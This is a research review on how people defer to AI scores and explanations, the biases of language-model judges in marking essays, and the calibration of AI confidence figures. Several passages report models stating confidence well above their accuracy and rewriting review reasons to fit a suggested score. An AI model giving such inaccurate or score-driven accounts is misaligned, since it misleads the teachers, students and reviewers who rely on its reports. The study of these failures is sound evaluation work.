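Prose can give reasons, which a bare number can't. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 people abstract visual puzzles, each a pattern with a missing piece. Participants chose a piece and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's choice, followed by an explanation, and could change their answer and rating after each. The explanation was either a paragraph written by a language model or a heat map of the parts of the puzzle that had influenced the AI.

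| | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate, but only the explanation made them more confident. Since the explanation didn't improve their accuracy, the extra confidence was unearned on these puzzles. However, the AI's answer was a puzzle piece, not a score, and the averages combine the paragraphs with the heat maps, so the experiment doesn't show that prose persuades people more than numbers do.

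Two further experiments by Cohen and colleagues come closer to that comparison. Some participants saw the AI's answer with a written explanation, and others saw it with the AI's probability for each possible answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten. In one experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with 20 people in each group:

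| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The model's explanations made people much more likely to accept its correct answers and better at spotting its mistakes. Unlike a probability, written reasoning about a logic question gives readers something to check. Even so, people who read the explanations failed to correct more than half of the model's errors.

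The other experiment used the visual puzzles again, with 100 participants. People who read a model's explanation recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5%. This difference could be due to chance, and the explanations and probabilities came from different AI systems. But it makes sense that prose would be less useful when readers can't easily check it against a picture.

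Numbers also seemed to have little influence in a trivia tournament that Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI, Take the Wheel*. Teams of experienced players chose an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with a confidence figure and a short explanation, and then gave a final answer. One of the researchers watched the recordings and noted the reasons teams mentioned when they revised their answers. Teams mentioned agreement between the AIs in 54.8% of cases, their own knowledge in 35.0%, an explanation in 4.4% and a confidence figure in 2.2%. Confidence was also a poor predictor of whether a team switched to an AI's answer.

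In one round, one AI agreed with the team's answer with 95% confidence, while the other gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players switched to the less confident AI's answer because its explanation cited the text of the question, and they were right to switch. A team may still be swayed by a score that nobody mentions aloud. Unlike people who use a model only occasionally, the players had also seen confident AIs make absurd mistakes. One AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately barred it from answering on its own for the rest of the game.

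In both studies, the figure accompanied an answer that people could consider separately, whereas a score of 7 out of 10 for an essay is the whole judgment. The explanations also contained more information than the probabilities did. These experiments therefore show that reasons can be more persuasive than a confidence figure, but they do not show whether people would defer more to a 7 than to the words "quite good".

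### Risk scores in use

People who work with risk scores do not always defer to them. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff at a child maltreatment hotline who decide which reports need a closer look. Their decisions changed once a tool showed them a risk score for each case, so they were paying attention to it. But the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score, and the staff were less likely to follow it when it did, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

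The hotline staff could do this partly because they had other information. The errors came from miscalculated data about a family's earlier contact with child welfare services, and according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the staff could see the correct records. The Greek teachers also had the evidence in front of them but corrected only part of the error, so access to the facts helps but isn't always enough. The two studies are hard to compare more closely because the hotline staff were handling real cases with serious consequences, while the teachers were filling in an anonymous survey.

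Experts can also give a model's number too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without seeing an AI's estimated probabilities of various conditions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its probabilities, they moved their own estimates toward them, but not far enough, and on average their assessments did not improve.

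If the radiologists had only underweighted the AI's opinion, they would still have done somewhat better with it than without it. But they also mistakenly treated it as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. Suppose half the patients in a group have a disease, and the same shadow leads both the radiologist and the AI to estimate a 70% chance that a patient has it. If they had used separate evidence, the combined probability would be about 84%. Because both estimates come from the same shadow, it should stay close to 70%, and a radiologist who raises it to 84% has counted the shadow twice.

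As a result, the AI helped when its confidence was very high and made things worse when its confidence was low. People can therefore give a score too little authority on average but too much in particular cases. The same problem affects a teacher who sees a model's mark. If the same fluent opening paragraph impressed the teacher and raised the model's mark, the high mark is weaker confirmation of the teacher's judgment than it seems.

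Judges in the United States have also often departed from risk scores for defendants. It is hard to tell from court records whether they were right, because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released. Agarwal and colleagues ran an experiment partly to avoid this problem. Frequent overrides show that a score does not control the decision, but the score may still have too much or too little influence, given its accuracy.

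### The missing experiment

The direct comparisons of numbers and words do not support a general rule that people defer more to numbers. Forecasters gained no overall credibility from percentages, and people who were paid to persuade moved toward words. The best evidence for it comes from the experiments on quantification fixation, in which people gave a consideration more weight when it was a number and the competing one was not. But those experiments tested how people choose between options, not how far they defer to someone's judgment. The teachers and pathologists show that professionals may accept a model's number when they shouldn't, but they might have accepted the same judgment in prose just as readily.

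Two registered trials come close to the needed comparison between numbers and prose. In *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos planned to give about 1,500 teachers no AI advice, an AI's grade, or the grade with some context and a one-sentence reason. They also planned to vary whether the grade was accurate in some cases. This would show what a reason adds to a number, but no group gets the judgment in words alone. In *Teacher Biases and AI*, teachers mark a real student's work with no AI, an ordinary chatbot, or an assistant designed to give either fair or harsh guidance. The trial varies the quality of the advice but does not separate marks from comments.

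A better test would have teachers mark an essay, see a language model's judgment of it and then mark it again. One group would see only a number, such as 62 out of 100, a second only a short verdict, such as "reasonable but uneven", and a third both. A fourth group would mark the essay twice without seeing the model's judgment, to show how much marks change without it. The model's judgment would match that of a panel of experienced markers for half the essays and be 20 points too high or too low for the rest.

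To calculate the weight of advice for the verdicts, the researchers would need to know what mark each one corresponds to. They could ask other teachers to translate the words into marks, much as Thaler and colleagues asked participants to turn phrases into percentages. They would also have to separate reasons from verdicts, because a teacher who reads that the essay ignores an obvious objection has learned something about the essay and may be right to change the mark, whatever form the verdict takes. They could give the same reasons to half of each group to measure how much of the influence comes from the reasons and how much from the form of the verdict.

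Teachers could move further toward a number than toward words without giving the number unearned authority. A mark of 62 is more specific than "reasonable but uneven", so an accurate 62 deserves more weight. An experiment could account for this by including a group that sees a range, such as 55 to 70, which is about as vague as the words. Wrong judgments would be the most revealing. If teachers followed a number that was 20 points off but resisted an equally wrong verdict in words, the form of the judgment would be misleading them. If they followed both equally, a school could not protect its students by replacing the model's scores with comments.

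## What judge scores and rubric totals measure

How much a teacher should defer to a model's mark depends on how accurate such marks are. Researchers test accuracy by giving models work that people have already marked, or by changing something in the prompt that should not affect the score. The results depend heavily on the kind of work. Models rank answers to physics questions much as people do, but on essays, two models can match human markers equally well by the usual measure and still differ from each other by a fifth of the scale. Most of the models in these studies are weaker than newer ones, so the exact figures may already be out of date.

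### Severity

Severity is a rater's steady tendency to score higher or lower than other raters. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured it in 12 models from four companies. Each model scored the same 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national high-school exam, three times on the exam's 0-to-1,000 scale. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the main analyses before collecting any data.

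On average, the most lenient model, Meta's Llama 3.3, gave marks 30 points above the human ones, while the harshest, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave marks 189 points below them. Yet their correlations with the human marks were almost the same, at 0.50 for Llama and 0.53 for Sonnet, and the correlations for all 12 models were between 0.47 and 0.56.

A model's correlation with human marks doesn't measure how harshly it marks, because subtracting 189 from every mark the model gives would leave the correlation unchanged. A school that picks a model by this correlation therefore can't tell from it how many students the model will fail. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed when humans marked them but failed when Amazon's Nova Lite did.

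The human marks are only a rough reference because they came from websites where students submit practice essays, and the data do not identify the markers. If those markers were too generous, the models would look harsher than they are. But the 219-point gap between Llama and Sonnet does not depend on the human marks, since both models marked the same essays. Sunkavalli also used four sets of English essays that two trained people had each marked. The two people's averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the averages of the harshest and most lenient of 11 models differed by 15% to 33%. Eleven markers will spread out more than two, but after allowing for that, the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people.

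A school can correct much of this if it measures it first. Sunkavalli took 100 essays with human marks, worked out how far each model was off on average and adjusted its other marks by that amount. For Nova Lite, the share of essays wrongly failed fell from 56% to 10%, though the share wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%. A single adjustment can't fully correct a model whose harshness varies with the quality of the essay. Compared with the human markers, all 11 models were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones in two of the English sets, and most did the opposite in another set. The right adjustment may also depend on the wording of the rubric. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubrics, the order of the models from harshest to most lenient changed considerably for the English one but hardly at all for the Portuguese one.

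Averaging several marks from the same model does little to improve accuracy. For nine of the 12 models, a single mark already had a reliability of at least 0.80, and averaging mostly makes the marks more consistent without removing the errors they share.

### New versions and missing ones

A correction for severity may stop working when the company replaces the model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays:

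| Change of model | Average change in marks, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two school years, equally good students would seem to have lost 133 points. Agreement with human marks clearly changed in four of the five cases, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that updates would change severity but not agreement, which would have made the change hard to spot. Schools can detect such shifts by marking the same essays with both versions. Twenty essays were usually enough to reveal four of the five shifts, and the smallest took about 100.

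Sunkavalli also had the models mark 12 fixed essays at intervals, to catch any model that changed during the study. The marks on those essays showed no such change, but Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli's account before the English essays were marked, because its provider had classed it as a legacy model. A student who appeals a mark from a withdrawn model cannot have the same model mark the work again.

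A newer model is not necessarily a more accurate judge either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four successive models from MiniMax on pairs of answers for which the better answer was known. Accuracy changed by no more than about two percentage points from one release to the next, and all of those changes could be due to chance.

### Earlier scores in the prompt

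Anchoring matters for judge scores because automated systems often include the record of earlier attempts when they ask a model to score a revision. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect with eight models, 20 fixed texts and 192,000 requests for a score from 0 to 5. Some requests contained only the task, the text and the rubric. Others added that the text was a revision, or gave an attempt number and an earlier score as well. That earlier score was drawn at random from below 4, the passing score.

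Seven of the eight models gave the same texts lower scores when the prompt included an earlier score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores dropped by an average of 0.71 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. The average drop was 0.41 points for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Two Llama 3 models hardly reacted, with an average drop of only 0.03 points for the larger one.

The earlier score alone may not have caused these drops, because the prompt also said that the text was a revision and which attempt it was. A smaller test on one summary isolates the score's effect better, since the researchers varied only the earlier score, from 1.0 to 3.9. GPT-4.1's new score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier one, an anchoring index somewhat below the 0.36 from Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment. On a piece of creative writing, however, the size of the earlier score hardly mattered.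 GPT-4.1 gave the digit 5 a probability of 0.93 when the prompt included no earlier score, but gave nearly all the probability to 4 when it included any of the four earlier scores. Perhaps any failing score was enough to suggest that the text had a flaw.

The researchers also told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores when it judged the summary. With that instruction, the size of the earlier score no longer affected the new one, but including an earlier score still lowered the new score by 0.46 points, about as much as before. Asking the model to first reason through each criterion increased the drop to 0.63 points.

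An earlier score can be useful information, and nobody had told the models these were random. The harm is easier to see where the right answer is known. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 recheck 222 marketing messages that an older system had put in the wrong category. It corrected 21.6% of them when the prompt left out the old category, and 11.3% when the prompt included it. For 219 other messages, the researchers supplied a false earlier category, and accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. The warning did work on these messages. With it, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the prompt included the false category. Leaving earlier verdicts out of the prompt is still the safer fix, because the warning works on some tasks and fails on others.

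*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) identifies three other details of the prompt that can change a score: the order of the rubric, the labels for the scores and the score attached to a reference answer. When Yang, Hou and Yang swapped the order of the two answers in each pair, MiniMax's M2.7, one of their more accurate judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts. Taking a majority vote among repeated verdicts did little to improve accuracy, because a model tends to make the same mistake each time. For the smallest model they tested, accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five.

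### Edits that should change the verdict

A judge that gave every essay a 7 would pass all these tests, since no irrelevant detail would change its score. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested whether judges respond to edits that matter. They had seven judges assess whether scientific claims went further than the evidence. Some edits made a claim broader, for instance by extending a finding about one river basin to all basins. Others made it firmer, for instance by deleting "may". A separate group of edits changed only formatting, tone or word order.

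Three people read each pair of sentences without knowing which one had been edited. The researchers kept an edit only if most of them agreed that it had the intended effect, so the test does not rely on one model's opinion of another. The model judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. They did worst when an edit removed a hedge such as "may", changing their verdict only 21.0% of the time. When an edit extended a claim to a new subject, they changed it 44.5% of the time.

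The judges gave ratings on a scale, and the researchers chose the cutoff between verdicts, so some ratings may have moved in the right direction without crossing it. Judges might also be better at spotting a wrong calculation than an overstated claim. But many rubrics require judging whether an essay's claims fit its evidence, and a high reliability coefficient would not show that a model does this poorly.

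Chen and colleagues found that a judge's agreement with human verdicts can be weak evidence too. In five public sets of labeled answers of the kind that developers use to check judges, simple programs that used only surface features, such as length, reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set. Guessing between two answers gets about half right. In another set, RewardBench, the makers had tried to stop length from revealing which answer was better by keeping the better one no longer than the worse one. As a result, the shorter answer was correct in 59.7% of pairs. A judge that went by length could therefore agree with people more often than chance on such sets, though these results don't prove that judges do go by length.

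A model's own opinions may also affect its scores. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, asked models to rate how persuasive arguments were. Even when told to judge only the rhetoric, the models gave a bare assertion that matched their beliefs from training a higher score than a well-made argument against it. A student who argues skillfully for a view the model rejects could lose marks in the same way.

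### Marking schemes and matching averages

A teacher might hope to correct a model's severity with a marking scheme or marked examples. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, tried both on short physics essays from Durham University. Five models marked 55 scripts of five essays each, some by students and some by AI systems. Five experienced people had marked the same scripts out of 100.

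| Marks from | Average mark | Standard deviation | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.3 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 0.05 |
| Models without guidance | 52.4 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| Models with the marking scheme | 53.6 | 9.8 | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| Models with the scheme and sample scripts | 64.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 0.03 |

The last two columns compare the average of the models' five marks with the average of the five people's, but the figures for the people compare individual markers with one another. A rank correlation measures how closely two markers agree on the order of the scripts.

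Giving the models the marking scheme that the human markers had used, a general guide to the course and the ideas an essay might include, raised the models' average mark by only 1.2 points. Adding five sample scripts with their human marks, from near the bottom of the range to near the top, brought the average within 2.3 points of the human one. It also reduced the spread of the models' marks to less than that of the human marks. The models still ranked the scripts differently from the human markers.

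Averages can match even when markers disagree about every student's place. Suppose people give three essays 50, 60 and 70, and a model gives them 70, 60 and 50. Both sets of marks average 60 and have the same spread, but the model ranks the essays in reverse order and is off by 13.3 points on average. A model that gave all three essays 60 without reading them would be off by only 6.7 points. The sample scripts probably reduced the models' error in a similar way, by showing them roughly which marks people give.

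The models' error was 3.2 points, less than half the 6.8 points by which two people typically differed. This does not make the models better markers, because their error is measured from the average of five people's marks, and averaging cancels out much of what makes any one person's marks unusual. A model can get close to that average by keeping its marks near the middle.

The study also does not show that the models ranked the essays badly, because the human markers hardly agreed on an order either. Yeadon and colleagues put the reliability of a single human marker at 0.035, and a standard formula then gives about 0.15 for the average of five. Even if a marker always recognized an essay's true quality, their marks would correlate with that average at only about 0.39. With 55 essays, the margin of error is about 0.25 in either direction, so a fairly good marker could have looked useless.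 A single mark on essays like these therefore deserves very little authority, whether it comes from a person or a model.

More specific rubrics have had mixed results. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) describes a study by Morjaria and colleagues in which ChatGPT marked 60 short answers from medical students. Without a rubric, it was too generous by about 0.4 points on a 5-point scale, and a question-specific rubric removed that difference. Yet across prompts, ChatGPT and the human markers differed by at least a point in 65% to 80% of comparisons, so here too the averages agreed better than the individual marks. Yeadon and colleagues note that Kortemeyer and colleagues, using a thermodynamics exam, found that very detailed rubrics could make a model's marks less accurate.

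A school could also ask a model to write the rubric, but the school would still have to test it. Chen and colleagues cite an audit by Roy and colleagues, who concluded that no source of rubrics was at once reliable, good at predicting people's preferences and hard to exploit.

Splitting a mark into criteria can also make it look more detailed than it is. ENEM has five criteria worth 200 points each, and a marker's general impression of an essay may influence all five marks, which psychologists call a halo effect. There is no good evidence that models are more prone to this than trained people. Sunkavalli's first comparison suggested that models were at least as prone to it, but the result reversed when Sunkavalli compared models and people on the same essays and criteria. Asking the models for each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the effect.

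### Reasons that follow the score

Judge scores often come with a few sentences of explanation, which can look like separate evidence for the score. *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (Preiss and Yang, 2026) tested whether the explanation changes when the prompt suggests a score. Older Llama and Falcon models reviewed 98 pieces of health research that specialists had rated from 1 to 4. They reviewed each piece twice, once without guidance and once with the specialists' score in the prompt.

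The suggested score influenced the models, but they did not simply copy it. In a separate check, the researchers suggested every score from 1 to 4 for the same research, and the final score matched the suggestion in 32% of cases. A model that ignored the suggestions would have matched them 25% of the time. When the researchers suggested the specialists' score, every model became more accurate. The largest model matched the specialists on 64% of the pieces without a suggestion and on 84% with one.

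The model's reasons usually changed when its score did. In reviews where the model first scored the research too low and then matched the specialists' score, the balance of sentences about strengths over sentences about weaknesses typically grew by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points where the score stayed too low. When a score that had been too high came down, the model wrote less about novelty and world-leading work.

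Preiss and Yang used other models to classify the sentences, and part of the pattern could be ordinary variation between two runs, since a review that is more favorable by chance tends to end in a higher score. But the research under review was the same both times, and only the suggested score was new. If a model can write a more favorable review of the same work after being given a higher score, a favorable review does not independently confirm a high score.

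When the models scored research too high, their reviews covered less than a quarter of the weaknesses in the specialists' reports, and when they scored it too low, their reviews covered more than three quarters of the strengths the specialists listed. A reader checking a high score should therefore look for problems in the work itself, because the model's review may not mention them.

### Where judge scores do better

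The models that could not reproduce a ranking of the Durham essays did much better on physics questions with definite answers. Yeadon and colleagues gave them 1,151 answers to school and textbook questions, which three people had also marked. Without the correct solution, the rank correlation between the models' average mark and the human mark was 0.85. Giving them the solution raised this to 0.89 and cut the average error from 12.7% to 8.3% of the available marks. The individual human markers differed from their own majority verdict by 5.1%. GPT-3.5 had written all the answers, so students' work might be harder to mark. Three of the models also did well at judging graphs, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.91.

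These results depend on a correct answer key. With a false solution, the average error rose to 31.6%. On five longer questions, all five models gave no marks to an answer that deserved full marks. The models relied on the false key more than it deserved, much as people may defer to a score.

Disagreement between models can show which marks a person should check. A teacher who re-marked the 20% of school and textbook answers on which the models disagreed most would cover 59% of the total error. For the essays, choosing scripts this way would be worse than choosing them at random. When two models disagree about a question with one right answer, at least one of them must be wrong, but an essay may have no single correct mark.

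In some tasks, models agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. On a set of answers to technical questions, Yang, Hou and Yang's best judge had an agreement score of 0.62 with the human labels, compared with 0.56 between people. On one of Sunkavalli's English essay sets, the best model had a correlation of 0.69 with a trained marker, while a second trained marker had 0.62. On the other three sets, the second marker agreed more closely with the first than the model did.

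The highest agreement comes from AlGhamdi's own experiment at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia. Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that can work through files on its own, marked 60 handwritten computer graphics exams in about 45 minutes. On 20 of those exams, its totals correlated at 0.97 with AlGhamdi's and differed by an average of 0.85 marks out of 20.

That figure slightly overstates the agreement, because AlGhamdi revised some marks before calculating the correlation. AlGhamdi marked the papers before seeing Claude's marks, but then reviewed the disagreements, raising eight marks for individual items to match Claude's and overriding seven of Claude's. On another 15 papers, where nobody revised anything, the correlation was still 0.95, and it was 0.93 when Claude marked them again a week later. However, Claude's first totals for those papers averaged 1.18 marks higher than AlGhamdi's.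 AlGhamdi was also the only human marker, so the experiment shows how well Claude matched one teacher.

Agreement also varied within the exam. Claude gave the same mark as AlGhamdi for 99 of 100 multiple-choice answers but for only 11 of 20 drawings. On two questions about refresh rates, it tended to give marks for correct definitions that did not answer the question. When students lost marks, its comments explained the mistake correctly in 93% of cases overall but in only 3 of 11 for the drawings. The teacher therefore has good reason to accept Claude's multiple-choice marks and check its marks for the drawings, but a student who sees only a total out of 20 cannot tell which marks came from which type of question.

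## What confidence figures measure

A confidence figure beside each of Claude's exam marks could help a student decide which marks to question. If the multiple-choice marks came with 99% and the marks for drawings with 55%, the total out of 20 would be much easier to interpret. But the figures would have to be calibrated, so that about nine in ten marks given 90% confidence were right. This can be checked only across a large group of marks, because a single mark given 90% confidence could be right or wrong.

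### Calibration error

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states one of three figures each time:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap in points | Gap × share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 | 3 |
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 15 | 9 |

The sum of the last column, 12 points or 0.12, is the expected calibration error. In general, researchers sort answers into groups by stated confidence and calculate:

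expected calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |share correct − average stated confidence|

Anyone who took this model's 95% literally would expect three mistakes in those 60 answers and get 12.

A low calibration error doesn't make the figures useful. If the same model had stated 75% every time, its error would have been zero, because 75 of the 100 answers were correct, but nobody could have used the figures to decide which answers to check. Researchers also measure how well the figures separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Assigning figures at random gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The model in the table gets 0.59.

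The calibration error also depends on how researchers form the groups. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) calculated it twice for the same answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The error was 0.082 when the groups covered equal stretches of the scale and 0.051 when they held equal numbers of answers.

Recent models differ widely in calibration. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave itself an average chance of 61.7% and settled 10.3% of them. This selection method made overconfidence more likely, because a model that picks the problems it rates as most solvable will pick many that it has overrated. ChatGPT did tend to give higher figures to the problems it went on to solve.

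*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found a smaller gap for GPT-5.6 Sol, which stated about 98% confidence on question answering and was correct about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, and only mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. A model's accuracy is a poor guide to its calibration. Of the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the most accurate was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

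### Commitment and correctness

A confidence figure that is too high could still roughly estimate the chance of being right, just as a thermometer that reads five degrees too high still measures temperature. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested whether stated confidence is mainly an estimate of this kind.

Eight models answered questions and then, in a separate request, rated their confidence, either from 0 to 100 or by choosing one of ten labeled levels. These requests did not mention the task that followed. Each model then saw its own answer again and had to decide whether to show it to an imaginary user or replace it with "I don't know". Kumaran used the confidence ratings to predict whether each answer was right and whether the model would choose to show it.

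The ratings predicted commitment much better than correctness. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for commitment than for correctness. For the four models that answered without first reasoning step by step, the 0-to-100 ratings had an AUROC for correctness between 0.51 and 0.68, so some were barely better than guessing. Confidence computed from the same models' token probabilities had an AUROC for correctness between 0.62 and 0.80, and predicted commitment and correctness about equally well.

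The gap could arise even if the ratings are estimates of correctness. If a model withheld every answer it rated less than 60% likely to be right, its ratings would predict its decisions perfectly but correctness less well, because some answers rated 80% are wrong. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed from the ratings everything that the token probabilities could account for. If the ratings were only noisy estimates of correctness, the remainder should have predicted nothing. For the labeled ratings of the four models, the remainder still predicted whether a model would commit to an answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it did not predict correctness, with a median of 0.49.

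Kumaran also applied a simple classifier to the internal activity of Gemma 4, an open model from Google, just after the model had answered and before the second task appeared. The classifier predicted the model's later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 and whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. Something close to a decision to commit was therefore already present before the model saw the second task.

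Removing the token probabilities is a fair test only if they are a good measure of the evidence for an answer. They are a poorer measure in models that reason at length, because much of the uncertainty lies in the earlier steps rather than in the final token. In those models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons. All eight models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, so a model's commitment to an answer is weak evidence that the answer is correct. A stated 95% is a good sign that the model would give the answer to a user, which makes the answer somewhat more likely to be right but doesn't mean it has a 95% chance of being right.

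### Round numbers

In one of Kumaran's tests, more than 98% of Gemma 4's confidence ratings were 100. Dai and Wang found a milder version of this pattern in six models, which rated their confidence from 0 to 100 when answering questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Between 89% and 97% of the ratings were multiples of five.

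| Model | Most common figure | How often the model gave it | Share of those answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% |

A confidence score of 100 from Gemini meant the same in practice as a 90 from Maverick, and a 100 from the smaller Qwen model meant less than either. Someone who chooses between two models' answers by picking the higher score may easily pick the worse answer.

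When Dai and Wang asked for a rating from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100, every model's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better, and calibration error fell, for example from 0.15 to 0.11 for Gemini. A 0-to-5 scale did worse than both. The 0-to-20 scale loses little detail because each step equals five points on the usual scale, where models rarely use anything but multiples of five. The improvement was modest, and Gemini remained overconfident.

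Other variations suggest that models favor certain figures partly because of number patterns learned from text. In one, the scale ran from 60 to 100, and the prompt explained that 60 meant no confidence at all. The ratings bunched even more tightly near the top and separated right answers from wrong ones less well, whereas a model translating an estimate onto the scale should have spread its ratings over the new range. When the scale ran from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of the ratings were still multiples of five. When it ran from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's ratings fell clearly outside the permitted range.

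Dai and Wang also examined token probabilities in two of the models. On the 0-to-100 scale, multiples of five received 92% to 94% of the probability among the leading candidates, though they are only about a fifth of the available numbers. People write round numbers more often than others, so a model trained to continue human text would likely favor them after the word "confidence". This explanation fits the results, but Dai and Wang did not examine the training text, so their study does not prove it. Welsh and colleagues found that rounding is a weak sign of doubt in people, whereas these models round almost regardless of doubt.

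Changing the prompt can make models give fewer extreme probabilities. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) had models judge how likely a statement was before and after a new piece of information. Asking for five estimates with weights instead of one probability reduced the share of answers at the very ends of the scale in all 15 setups, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. In many setups, the averaged estimates also moved less in response to the new information. The statements had no known probabilities, so the experiment can't show which estimates were more accurate.

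### Numbers, words and "I don't know"

If models have habits in how they use digits, words might express uncertainty better. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, with 450 short logic stories. In a typical story, a stamp is in a yellow, white or black case, and it is not in the black one. The question is whether it is in the yellow one. The facts leave the answer open in this story and others like it, 300 in all, and settle it in the other 150.

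The model answered in three formats. It completed a sentence by saying that the stamp "is" or "might be" in the yellow case, answered a question with the option of saying "I don't know", or rated its confidence from 1 to 5. When the facts left the answer open, it wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when completing the sentence, 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when giving a score.

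The score did badly even though the researchers counted anything below 5 as uncertain. But the model had to give its score without first writing an answer, so some of the 5s might have reflected certainty that the facts did not settle the question. The result also covers only one small model, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, on one kind of puzzle.

Still, the model seems to have had a signal of uncertainty that hardly affected its scores. Mazzaccara and colleagues identified 20 patterns of internal activity that pushed the model toward words like "might". When they amplified these patterns, 32 of 34 wrongly certain sentences became uncertain, and 30 of 82 wrongly certain answers became "I don't know". Only one of 241 mistaken scores of 5 changed.

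An earlier training study suggests the opposite. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each question from a model and measured how much they agreed. They added a phrase to each answer to reflect that agreement, such as "very likely" for 80% to 90%, and trained the model on the results. They then scored how closely the certainty of the model's wording matched the consistency of its answers, where 0.5 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. On the main question set, the model OLMo 2 13B scored 0.52 before training, 0.58 when a prompt asked it to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after training. A version that gave numbers instead of phrases scored 0.81 and was also slightly ahead on two other question sets.

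For that version, Eikema and colleagues added a component that calculated a number from the model's internal representation of the question and answer, instead of having the model write the number as text. Habits about which digits usually follow which words therefore did not directly affect the result. The version's small lead may also come from the scoring method, because a second model had to judge how certain a phrase sounded, while numbers could be used directly. The two studies are therefore compatible. With training, numbers can express a model's uncertainty about as well as words can, but a number that a model writes after its answer without that training may not.

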